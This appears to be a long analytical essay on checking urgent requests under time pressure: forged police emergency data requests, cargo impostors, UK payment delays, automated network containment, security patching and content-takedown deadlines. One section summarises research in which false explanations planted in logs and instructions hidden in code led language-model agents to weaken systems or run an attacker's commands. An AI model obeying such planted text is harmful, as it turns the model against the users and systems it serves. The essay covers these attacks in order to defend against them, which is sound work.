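American police normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to get a customer's data from a technology or phone company, and getting one can take days. The U.S. Code (2010) lets the company disclose data to a government body without one if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the danger leaves no time to wait. The law does not require disclosure, so the company has to decide.

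To make an emergency data request, an officer emails the company or uses its online portal, describes the danger and names the account. No judge sees the request. An employee checks that it seems to come from a police force and describes a real emergency, then sends the records. Apple's *Emergency Government / Law Enforcement Information Request* form must come from an official email address and include a supervisor's name and phone number. Under Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* for police outside the United States, Apple may ask the supervisor to confirm the emergency if it hands over data. But the officer supplies the supervisor's details, so an impostor can name an accomplice, and Apple may call after it has already sent the data.

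Emergency requests for customer data are common. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands for customer data in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in about 90% of cases. In the European Union, emergency requests to eight online companies rose from 2,657 in 2018 to 28,608 in 2024, according to the SIRIUS Project's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025).

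### How forged requests succeed

In 2021, members of the hacking groups Recursion Team and Lapsus$, several of them teenagers, sent forged emergency requests from hacked police and government accounts. Apple, Meta and the chat platform Discord gave them user data, according to *Fraudulent emergency data requests*, a guide by Kodex, a company that screens police requests for other firms. Bloomberg reported that criminals used such data to break into victims' accounts and to extort women and minors, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

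These emails came from real government accounts, so checking the address could not have exposed them. A reviewer is also unlikely to know the sender, because the United States alone has about 18,000 police organisations (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022) and many thousands of other agencies around the world can send requests.

Some forgeries succeed without a stolen account. In October 2023 a man posing as a police officer obtained a woman's home address and phone logs from Verizon, then arrived at her home armed. According to the digital-rights group EFF, he used a Proton Mail address, which anyone can open, and the name of an officer who did not exist. His request also lacked a form that his state requires for search warrants. A reviewer could have noticed any of these problems without making a phone call.

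The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warns companies about a growing trade in stolen government email accounts. One seller claimed to control accounts from more than 25 countries. Some forgers wrote that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. PayPal refused a forged international request about child trafficking, even though the request included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises reviewers to look for doctored signatures and for laws that don't fit the country the request comes from.

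These checks catch careless forgers, but careful ones can still succeed. According to TechSpot's summary of a *Wired* investigation, a group that sells people's personal details impersonated the Jacksonville sheriff's office in 2025 and got a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address from Charter Communications, an internet provider. The group registered the web address jaxsheriff.us, which resembles the office's real address, jaxsheriff.org. It also faked the office's phone number and used the names and badge numbers of real officers. A member calling himself Exempt said the job took 20 minutes. He also claimed that the group had made as many as 500 such requests and that similar tricks had worked on Apple and Amazon. He had an interest in exaggerating, though he gave *Wired* documents and recordings to support parts of his account.

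Forging a police request costs little. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, found a seller offering American police email accounts for $1,000 each and forged police identification for another $500. Exempt said he had received $1,200 for revealing one person's details, which is enough to buy an account. Because a forger can keep using the account until somebody notices, accepting requests only from genuine police addresses raises the forger's costs much less than it would if each account worked only once.

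### How many requests are false

Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests over 12 months and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second check. This is the closest available figure to a base rate for forged requests, but it may be too high, because a genuine officer can fail a check by not answering the phone, or too low, because a good forgery can pass. The companies that pay Kodex to screen requests may also attract more forgeries than others. Kodex has a commercial reason to publicise the problem because it sells the screening.

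Apple received 3,343 emergency requests between July and December 2025. It provided data for 2,652 of them (79%) and rejected or challenged 258 (8%) without providing any. For the remaining 433, it provided no data for other reasons, such as having none that matched. The 8% includes unclear requests and those that failed to show an emergency, so it does not measure how many were forged. Any forged request that obtained data is counted among the 2,652.

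The threshold from the payments example helps explain why companies comply so often. Let L be the harm of refusing a genuine request and F the harm of giving data to an impostor. If 30% of requests are forged, disclosing is better than refusing unless F is more than 2.3 times L. If 5% are forged, the threshold rises to 19 times L. When a request describes a kidnapping, few reviewers will believe that F is that much greater than L.

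Forgers know this and choose emergencies that exploit it. Kodex (2025) reported a rise early that year in forged requests that cited child sexual abuse material to get past the usual checks. A reviewer who relaxes checks as the described harm gets worse is therefore easiest to deceive with the most shocking story. Severity raises L, which is a reason to act on a lower probability that the request is genuine, but it does not raise that probability.

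### When the request is genuine

On 2 June 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from outside a shop in Overland Park, Kansas. Her family and the police asked Verizon to locate her phone, but the company did not release the information for several days. Once it did, searchers found her body in about 45 minutes.

The accounts differ on what caused the delay. Johnson (2021), in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, writes that Verizon refused because the police had no subpoena and complied four days later, when they obtained one. Her mother, Smith (2016), told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Melissa Smith* that customer service staff kept handling the calls themselves instead of passing them to someone more senior. Verizon's lawyers later told her that "ping" was the wrong word for the family to use, because it meant sending a signal to the phone. Staff could have looked up which phone mast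 it had last contacted, but nobody did. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2016) add that Verizon had no policy for deciding which emergencies justified disclosure.

The police concluded that the killer had murdered her on the day of the abduction, so a faster answer might not have saved her. Melissa Smith said the family did not hold Verizon responsible for the death. But nobody at Verizon could have known at the time that it was already too late. The delay also did nothing to protect against an impostor, because no one was using the time to verify the request. It came from a failure to escalate, which a company could prevent without lowering its standard of proof.

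By April 2016, 22 states had passed laws, named after Kelsey Smith, to help police locate phones in emergencies. Her mother testified that one such law had helped police in Lenexa, Kansas, find a baby in a stolen car in under 40 minutes. She also said no state had reported misuse by officers. That is reassuring about real officers, but it does not measure the risk from impostors.

### Calling a number the company already has

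The simplest remedy is to phone the police force and ask whether the officer sent the request. Android Authority reports that in 2022 Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, recommended a policy of confirmation calls. The number must come from the company's own records or a public directory, never from the request. TechSpot describes a recording of an Amazon employee calling to confirm a request that the hackers had made. The hackers shared the recording with *Wired*, so the call had presumably reached them. Amazon says it noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor.

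Calling a number from an independent directory also defeats the fake caller ID used against Charter. A hacker can make his call appear to come from the sheriff's office, but a call to the office's real number still reaches the office. This usually works against a stolen email account too, because the thief controls the officer's inbox but not the switchboard. Replying to the email only asks the thief to confirm his own request. The FBI advises contacting both the sender and the originating authority, but most of the benefit comes from contacting the authority.

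A call might take five or ten minutes when someone is on duty, and much longer when the request comes at night from a small department or a foreign force. Suppose the chance that the data will save a life halves with every hour of delay. A ten-minute call then reduces that chance by 11%. If 30% of requests are forged and calling exposes all of them, calling first is better than disclosing at once whenever F is more than a quarter of L. If only 5% are forged, F must be more than twice L.

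The company can reduce the delay by having one person find the records while another makes the call. If finding the records takes eight minutes, a ten-minute call delays the answer by only two. An automated agent could start both tasks as soon as the request arrives. It would also need a default action for when nobody answers. For example, it could send nothing to the original sender and instead call the local emergency dispatch centre with the location, so that staff there could send a patrol car.

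A call to verify a false request fails if a dishonest officer confirms it. Exempt's group claimed it was negotiating to rent a deputy's access in exchange for removing personal details from the internet. Asking the switchboard for a supervisor would make this kind of fraud harder.

### Portals, signatures and smaller disclosures

Kodex checks agencies and investigators before they send their first request. By its own count it has verified 15,000 agencies and 150,000 investigators. It also compares each request with the sender's past behaviour at all the companies that use the portal. A forger who emails 50 companies separately looks like a new correspondent to each, but the operator of a shared portal can see the whole pattern and close the account everywhere. Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 police users in the year it processed the 1,597 emergency requests.

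Using a portal takes an enrolled officer hardly any extra time, but an officer who has never used one must enrol during the emergency and has no history that would make the request credible. Over 80% of the more than 700 companies in a directory for police still accept requests by email, according to a Kodex review reported by TechSpot.

Criminals now target the portals that police use to request data, too. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes a compromised Kodex account from which a hacker could start requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Snapchat and others. Miller-Osborn found such access on sale for $2,000. ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Google confirmed someone had created a fake account in its police portal. Google said it had disabled the account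 before anyone used it to request data. A portal that resets passwords by email is especially weak, because anyone who gains access to a user's email can also take over the portal account.

Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake Emergency Data Requests used to acquire PII* describes a proposal for a government-run hub that would check requesters' identities before forwarding their requests. Companies would not each have to maintain a list of officers, but forgers would have a single, valuable set of accounts to target.

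A company can use digital signatures to check in under a second that the holder of a particular secret key approved a request. Hackers might take over an officer's account, as they did the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, so the key has to be kept separate from it, for example on a physical token. If the officer signs by logging in to the same account, the signature adds almost no protection.

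In 2021 American senators proposed the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which would require courts to sign certain orders digitally. It has not passed, and it would not solve this problem by itself, because an emergency request involves no court order. Police forces would also need their own keys to sign these requests.

Finally, a company can disclose less. If the police are looking for a missing person, the phone's latest location may be enough, and they can request messages and call logs later with a warrant. This doesn't delay the response and may speed it up, since Apple warns officers on its form that broader requests take longer to answer. But even a small disclosure can be dangerous, because a person's location is what a stalker posing as police would most want to know.

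The times below are rough estimates for an emergency in which the staff are available and trained.

| Remedy | Added time | If thieves use a lookalike address | If thieves control the police email account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an independently found number | 5 to 10 minutes, or longer at night | Works | Usually works, unless an insider confirms the request |
| Vetted portal | Seconds if enrolled, perhaps hours if not | Works | Fails if email access also opens the portal |
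| Signed request | Seconds | Works | Works only if the key is kept separately |
| Least data | None | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss, unless the thief needs only that item |

A call and a portal protect against different failures, so a company can use both. It might answer immediately when a known officer makes a typical request from a familiar device, and call if any of these conditions isn't met. To avoid the call, a forger would need to steal an account with a good history and imitate its owner's habits.

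If a forged request succeeds despite these checks, the victim should hear about it quickly. Apple's guidelines for foreign police say the user will be told 90 days after an emergency disclosure, with exceptions. That is too late for someone whose stalker now has her address. Immediate notice would protect her, but if the request was genuine, it could alert a kidnapper who has the kidnapped person's phone. A company can avoid this conflict by calling the police force again soon after the disclosure and warning the user at once if the force denies having sent the request.

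### Trucks that collect other people's goods

Freight thieves also impersonate people authorized to collect the goods. A company that needs to move goods often hires a broker, who offers the job to trucking firms online. A thief takes over a real firm's email account or copies its registration details, accepts the job in its name and arranges for a truck to collect the load. The driver gives the right reference number, so the warehouse hands over the goods. The owner may not discover the theft until days later, when the delivery fails to arrive.

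CargoNet, a company that collects reports of cargo theft, put losses in the United States and Canada at about $725m in 2025, around 60% more than in 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed, so thieves were taking more valuable loads. The figure covers all cargo theft, including burglaries and stolen trailers, and does not show how much impostors took.

Holding a truck at the gate delays the next one, but the delay costs far less than losing the load. If the goods are worth $200,000 and postponing collection until the next morning costs $500, the warehouse should postpone whenever the chance that the driver is an impostor exceeds 0.25%, or one in 400. This assumes that the warehouse can expose an impostor by morning. Even a moderately suspicious detail, such as a number plate that does not match the booking, can justify the wait.

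Calling the trucking firm works here too, if the broker uses a number that was on record before the booking. A number in a public register may be false, because a thief who has taken over a firm's registration can replace its phone number with his own. The safest number is one the broker has used for earlier jobs, though relying on such numbers favours established firms over honest new ones.

Most freight deadlines exist because the parties agreed to them, unlike the urgency of a kidnapping. Fresh food is an exception because it spoils, but a load of televisions does not lose its value overnight. The owner, the broker and the trucking firm can write into their contract that a failed identity check postpones collection without penalty. The warehouse worker then does not have to choose between breaking the schedule and releasing the load to someone whose identity is unconfirmed.

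### A legal right to delay a payment

British law has moved a deadline in this way for bank transfers. Banks previously had to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, according to Banking Exchange's *UK Mandates Banks to Reimburse Bank Transfer Fraud Victims*. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take longer when they suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into sending the payment. The official memorandum on the change, published by Better Regulation, gives the limit as a further 72 hours.

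The draft of the UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets a bank delay a payment only if it establishes reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the customer or others who could help it decide. It must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order, so a payment ordered on a Friday could wait until the following Thursday. According to the law firm EMM Legal, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do.

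A fraudster posing as bank staff may tell a customer to move all her savings within the hour. If the bank holds the payment instead of sending it when she asks, the hour passes and she still has her savings.

Suppose the time the bank needs to get a reliable answer averages one day and follows an exponential distribution, like the fraud desk's. If the bank must pay or refuse after one day, it will still have no answer in 37% of cases. If it can wait four days, that falls to 2%.

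The bank needs to use the extra time to find out who is receiving the money and why, perhaps from the receiving bank or the police. Asking the customer whether she placed the order won't reveal the fraud, because she did place it, and the fraudster may have coached her on what to tell the bank. The delay also gives her time to talk to a relative or to notice that the story makes no sense.

The delay burdens legitimate payers. Finextra reports that banks must compensate customers for interest and late fees caused by a delay, and quotes a security executive who warned that frozen accounts can disrupt essential payments such as mortgages. A bank can easily refund a late fee, but a family whose house purchase collapses may lose much more. The FCA, the financial regulator, wanted to minimise the effects on legitimate payers, including uncertainty about how long a payment would take.

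The effect of the right to delay payments on fraud is difficult to isolate. As the FCA notes, a separate requirement for banks to reimburse many victims took effect on 7 October 2024, just over three weeks before the right to delay. Reimbursement gives banks a strong reason to stop more fraud, so either rule could explain a change in losses after that month. A better test would measure how many payments banks delayed, how long the delays lasted, and how many of those payments proved fraudulent. If one in ten did, banks would be delaying nine honest customers' payments for each fraud they caught. The FCA planned to collect information from banks about their use of delays.

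Rules can also shorten deadlines, as when governments order platforms to remove content within hours. No rule can give a kidnapping victim more time, so a company that receives an emergency data request can only check it faster.

Matt Donahue, the founder of Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that financial firms worry about forged police requests to freeze accounts. In his example, an impostor first asks a company to hold the money in an account that supposedly belongs to a criminal. The company can undo a hold, so it may comply after a light check. Days or weeks later the same impostor, now a familiar contact, asks the company to transfer the money to a wallet supposedly controlled by investigators.

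A system that trusts senders more after each valid request is vulnerable to this approach. Kodex gives higher ratings to officials with a long history of valid requests, so a thief who steals such an official's account also gets its high rating. A company should therefore check a request to transfer money as if it were the sender's first request, even if the sender has asked for many freezes before.

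## Automated defence against attacks that may be staged

Many companies run security software that monitors their networks and acts against intruders without waiting for a person. Unlike the police impostors, who needed someone to grant their request, a forger can misuse this software just by faking signs of an attack. The software may then shut out the company's own staff or customers.

### From alert to containment

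Security software raises an alert when it detects something that intruders often do, such as running an unusual command or logging in from a new country. Most alerts have innocent causes. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes security teams that face tens of thousands of alerts a day, only a small fraction of them from genuine attacks.

Suppose a company gets 20,000 alerts a day and 20 are genuine. A detector that flags 95% of the genuine ones and 1% of the rest will flag 19 real attacks and about 200 harmless alerts, so only 9% of its flags are right. For 99% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in 100,000. A single suspicious sign is rarely that reliable, so the software has to combine several.

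According to Microsoft, its Defender software groups related signals from devices, accounts, email and other services into one incident, then identifies the accounts and machines the intruder controls and contains them. It can block a network address, disable a user's account or isolate a machine, which cuts off nearly all of the machine's connections except those to the security services. Microsoft says at least 99% of these actions are correct.

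In a case study from August 2026, Microsoft timed each step of Defender's response to a malicious file at QNET, a direct-selling company. At 09:23:20 two detectors raised alerts about a computer on which an employee had opened the file. Defender took 102 seconds to compare the alerts and choose a response. It began isolating the computer at 09:25:16 and finished 12 seconds later. The whole process took 128 seconds and required no action from QNET's staff.

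### Why minutes matter

The deadline is often when an intruder moves from the first machine to a second, because after that, isolating the first machine no longer contains the attack. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took 29 minutes on average to make this move in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. According to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report was almost two hours.

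If these times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 29 minutes, 7% of intruders have moved on within 128 seconds, 29% within ten minutes and 87% within an hour. Intruders also have a head start, because the first alert comes some time after the break-in. According to Microsoft's timeline for QNET, the malicious file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the intruder may have had most of an hour before Defender detected anything.

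Human defenders can take far longer to respond. In September 2026 attackers broke into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, and used AI agents for the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the attack. The delay was partly because the volunteers had to assemble in person.

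CrowdStrike's executives now consider the 29-minute measure out of date, because AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for human attackers. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell automated defences, so they benefit when customers believe people are too slow. Rapid7, another security company, found that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks.

### Turning the defence on its owner

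Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender can forge it. If a system blocks any address that seems to be attacking it, an attacker can therefore make it block other people by forging their addresses. Network Computing, a trade magazine, gave the example of forged packets that appear to come from every address owned by AOL, once a large internet provider. The system would then cut off all of AOL's customers.

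The remedy is to block an address only after the sender has completed an exchange of messages. Replies go to the address's real owner, so a forger elsewhere normally never sees them and cannot continue the exchange. A phone company gets the same protection by calling a police force on a number from a public directory.

False logins can have a similar effect. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop intruders from guessing. Anyone who knows the usernames of a company's staff can trigger these locks and keep the staff from working. Limiting the rate of attempts also protects against guessing. If a system accepts ten guesses every 15 minutes, an intruder gets 960 a day, which gives about a 0.1% chance of finding a password chosen at random from a million. But the limit also keeps out the real user if the system counts her attempts together with the intruder's. Some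 systems therefore count attempts from unfamiliar devices separately, so an employee can still log in from her usual laptop.

Combining many signals makes forgery harder but does not prevent it. daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* describes a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which a researcher simulated the signs of a serious attack. Defender responded by disabling every account, including the administrators', in Active Directory, the system that controls who can log in to a company's network. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) notes that the attack requires certain conditions, and a single demonstration does not establish how often it would work.

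The demonstration is compatible with Microsoft's 99% figure, which comes from real customers' networks, where staged attacks are presumably rare. Suppose Defender takes 1,000 containment actions and 990 are right. If forgers then provoke another 200 wrong ones, its precision falls to 82.5%, although the software has not changed. Agreement between several detectors may not help, because two detectors that watch the same computer are not independent sources if one person can control everything that happens on it.

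Microsoft says that a company's security team can undo all of Defender's automatic actions. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff can release an account or device by clicking on it. But they have to log in first, and in the SANS demonstration the administrators had lost their accounts too. The actions therefore stay reversible only if the company keeps an emergency account that the software cannot disable.

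### Keeping a false alarm small

The emergency account belongs on a list of accounts and addresses that the software may never block, along with services the company cannot work without, such as its payment processor. However, an intruder who takes over an exempt account is safe from automatic containment. Microsoft lets customers exempt accounts and other assets but advises against it for this reason. Keeping the list short and having people watch the exempt accounts closely limits both the risk of blocking something essential and the risk of protecting an intruder.

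Blocks should also expire. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* recommends blocking a single packet or stream where possible, and warns against blocking an address for too long, because internet providers reassign addresses and the next user may be innocent. When a block expires, access returns by default unless someone has confirmed the attack. One design doubles the length of the block after each new offence. Starting from one minute, an innocent user caught once is blocked for a minute, while an attacker caught ten times is blocked for about 17 hours in total. However, if addresses are easy to forge, an attacker can fake repeated offences from an innocent user's address and get that user blocked for just as long.

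An intruder may be able to wait out a block that expires. Microsoft's automatic isolation is also time-limited, so staff still have to investigate before the machine reconnects.

A scope limit caps the number of machines that one rule may isolate before a person approves more. If a company with 2,000 laptops sets the cap at 20 an hour, a staged alert can disconnect only 1% of them in the first hour. The cap also slows the response to a real attack that spreads quickly. When a rule reaches the cap, the software should call a person and take a milder step on the other machines, such as blocking direct connections between laptops. A rule that reaches the cap because it suddenly matches hundreds of machines may have found a large attack, or it may be faulty.

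### The same alert on a laptop and a hospital server

Some systems are too important to isolate without human approval. Suppose a detector raises the same alert about a laptop and about a hospital server that holds prescriptions and test results, and each alert has a 20% chance of indicating a real intruder. Isolating the laptop costs $500 in lost work if the alert is false and saves $50,000 if it is true. Isolating the server costs $400,000 if the alert is false, because the hospital must postpone operations and treat patients without their records. If the alert is true, isolating the server saves $1m after the cost of the outage.

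The software should isolate the laptop if the probability that the alert is true is above 1%, and the server if it is above 28.6%. At 20%, it should isolate the laptop at once but leave the server running, even though isolating the server would save 20 times as much if the alert were true.

The hospital can also ask an engineer, who checks independent evidence and is assumed, for simplicity, to be always right. Suppose the intruder takes 29 minutes on average to do the damage, again with an exponential distribution. While the engineer checks, the software can disconnect the server from the internet but keep it available to the wards. This milder step prevents 60% of the damage if the intruder is real and costs $10,000 if the alert is false.

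| Response | Value for the laptop | Value for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | +$9,600 | −$120,000 |
| Ask an engineer who answers in 5 minutes | +$8,400 | +$168,000 |
| Ask an engineer who answers in 30 minutes | +$3,600 | +$71,000 |
| Cut the internet connection, then ask and get an answer in 30 minutes | not considered | +$140,000 |

Asking the engineer first makes the response less valuable for the laptop, even if the answer comes quickly. For the server, asking first turns an expected loss into an expected gain. At night, though, when an answer may take half an hour, the hospital needs the milder step as well. Microsoft's automatic isolation currently covers only workstations, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

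The 20% figure is probably too high for the server if forgers know the rule. They would gain little from taking one laptop offline, but an extortionist could profit from a hospital outage, so a larger share of server alerts may be staged. The laptop's figures also don't scale to a whole fleet, because isolating all 2,000 laptops would stop the company's work and cost far more than 2,000 times $500. This is another reason to cap the number isolated.

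### AI agents that sort the alerts

Security teams must decide whether to close each alert or escalate it for investigation, and language-model agents now do some of this triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a test in which an agent receives one alert and searches a live store of security records before deciding. Wei and colleagues divide the work among several agents. One examines the sequence of activity, others collect evidence from outside systems, and another weighs the findings. This design produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent.

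An agent that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary alerts may still be fooled by planted evidence. Many logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as a username someone typed or a request that caused an error. An intruder can use this text to make a harmless event look dangerous or a real attack look harmless.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini et al., 2025) describes attacks on agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. The researchers caused errors whose records contained plausible but false explanations. The agents acted on these explanations and made "repairs" that weakened the systems' security. Before an agent reads the records, the researchers' defence removes any text that outsiders could have written. This reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at normal work, since diagnosing a fault seldom depends on such text. An agent that investigates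 intruders may need that text more often, so the defence could impair its work more.

Planted code can do more direct harm. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check someone else's code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the code led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's own computer. The institute concludes that organisations should not use such agents for cyber defence at all, and that requiring human approval does not solve the problem because hurried reviewers stop checking.

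That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, since it was a proof of concept and did not measure a success rate. The agents could do this damage because they were able to run programs. A triage agent that can only read records and close or escalate alerts could not run the attacker's commands, though false evidence might still lead it to close a real alert. A company can reduce that risk by letting the agent close an alert only on evidence that the suspect machine could not have altered, such as records from separate network equipment.

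### Updates that cannot wait for testing

A company faces a similar choice with an urgent security update. Installing it immediately may break the company's systems, while testing it first leaves them exposed to attack.

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 is the best-known failure. The company's software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the program also used small files to recognise new attacks, and CrowdStrike sent these to all customers at once to protect them quickly. One of these files referred to 21 pieces of input when the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one and crashed Windows. The automatic check that should have caught the error was also faulty.

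CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began to release these files in stages too, starting with a small group of computers and watching for crashes before sending them to more. It also added checks to the program and gave customers more control over when they receive the files. If the faulty file had gone to only 1% of the affected computers in the first two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

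The delay from staging a release need not reduce protection much. Rapid7 found that attackers begin exploiting serious flaws three days after disclosure on average. If that time is exponentially distributed, a release spread over six hours leaves an 8% chance that attacks start before it is complete, and most customers would not be among the first targets. However, staging catches only faults that show up early. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft traced part of a global outage in November 2026 to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing that summer.

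Most flaws do not justify skipping the tests. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that 100,000 flaws were disclosed in 2026 and that attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a $1m outage that two days of testing would prevent, and an attack would cost $10m. Skipping the tests is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack on this company within those two days exceeds 0.5%. For a typical flaw the chance is probably much lower, since attackers never use most flaws.

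### The PHP patches and the NSA outage

The chance was harder to judge in October 2026, when two serious flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gave civilian government agencies three days to install the patches. Two security companies had claimed that attacks had succeeded, then retracted the claims. CISA's warning covered both attempted and successful attacks, and the agency declined to say which it had seen. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026), published the same day, reports that attacks had succeeded.

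CISA also told organisations that could not patch at once to take their systems offline, and said that filters in front of a website might give some protection for a while. Dozens of governments and businesses had already taken sites offline. A filter is a provisional measure that allows time for testing, whereas taking a website offline protects it but guarantees an outage.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had itself recommended the patches. On 17 November, its internal network for classified messages failed. The NSA that day described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to PHP. He said in a television interview that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026,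 *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that he added, "That is what has happened at the NSA today."

The disruption lasted three days. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and then staggered their arrival, because logging in put the greatest strain on the network. Officials said a cyberattack did not cause the outage.

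Clayton blamed the patching but did not call it hurried in these remarks. The failure came almost four weeks after the NSA's own recommendation, and the agency described the work as scheduled. Outside experts raised the idea that haste was to blame. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing, but he was speaking about recent outages in general.

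## Orders to remove content within hours

Platforms that host other people's posts can have only hours to remove one when someone demands it. The limit is one hour for terrorist content in the European Union, three hours for official orders in India and 48 hours for intimate images in the United States.

These limits start when the platform receives the demand, whereas the harm starts when the post appears. The legal deadline may therefore be far from the time by which the platform must act to prevent the harm. Under a one-hour limit, a platform can obey the law by removing a video after 59 minutes, when thousands of people have already copied it, or break the law by taking 61 minutes to remove a video nobody has watched.

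### What the three laws require

The one-hour limit comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021). After receiving an order, a platform must remove the content or block access to it throughout the EU "as soon as possible and in any event within one hour". The regulation covers incitement, recruitment, threats and instructions for attacks. It exempts journalism, research, art and polemical views in public debate. According to Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, it was the first EU law to set binding rules for how hosting companies moderate illegal content.

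The TAKE IT DOWN Act (U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 12*) sets the American time limit for removing real and AI-generated intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. When asked to remove such an image, a platform must do so "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours after receiving such request", and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal ban on publishing these images took effect when the Act became law in May 2025. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

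India cut its limit from 36 hours to three on 20 February 2026. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, the new limit applies to court orders and reasoned notices from authorised officials. It does not apply to all user complaints, as SabrangIndia points out, but platforms have only two hours to act on complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images. Official notices can cover far more than terrorism. *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules 2025* (2025), from India's IT ministry, MeitY, lists public order, decency, defamation, friendly relations with foreign states and anything else that a law prohibits.

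| | EU: terrorist content | US: intimate images | India: official orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 hour | 48 hours | 3 hours |
| Who may send the demand | An authority chosen by a member state, not necessarily a court | The person shown, or someone they authorise | A court or an authorised official |
| What it must carry | Electronic signature, time stamp, reasons and exact web address | Signature, location of the image, statement of good-faith belief and contact details | A court's order, or an official's written reasons |
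| If the platform is late | A fine, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failure | Up to $53,088 per violation | Possible loss of immunity for what users post |
| If it removes lawful material | It must restore the material if a review succeeds, or risk a fine | No liability for a good-faith removal of apparently unlawful material | It keeps its immunity |

An EU platform can check the sender quickly, because the order carries a signature and the EU publishes a register of the authorities. The platform can also pause the one-hour deadline if the order contains manifest errors or too little information to carry it out. The hour starts again when the authority clarifies the order. But a platform that only disagrees about whether a video is terrorist content must comply first and challenge the order afterwards.

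An American platform has more time but less information. It can reject an incomplete request, but the Act allows electronic signatures and does not require an identity document. Even a platform that knows who sent the request may not be able to tell from the image whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

In India, Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised Framework for Takedown Notices to Online Intermediaries* explains that since November 2025 only officials of certain ranks may send notices, which must include specified details. Kumar gives the minimum police rank as Deputy Inspector General. The ministry, MeitY, presented these changes in *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* as safeguards to keep removals transparent and proportionate. Three months later, it cut the time platforms have to check a notice against these requirements and act on it from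 36 hours to three. ThePrint reports that the ministry's consultation draft had kept the 36-hour limit.

### Why a platform removes first

The threshold from the payments example shows how a platform would decide if it cared only about money. Suppose it earns $1 from a lawful image and has a 1% chance of paying the $53,088 penalty if it ignores a valid request. Ignoring a valid request costs it $531 on average, and removing a lawful image costs it $1, so it would remove any image if the chance that the request is valid exceeds 0.19%, or about one in 530.

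Asking a reviewer to look at the image might cost $5 and can save the platform at most $1, so the check would lose money even if every request were false.

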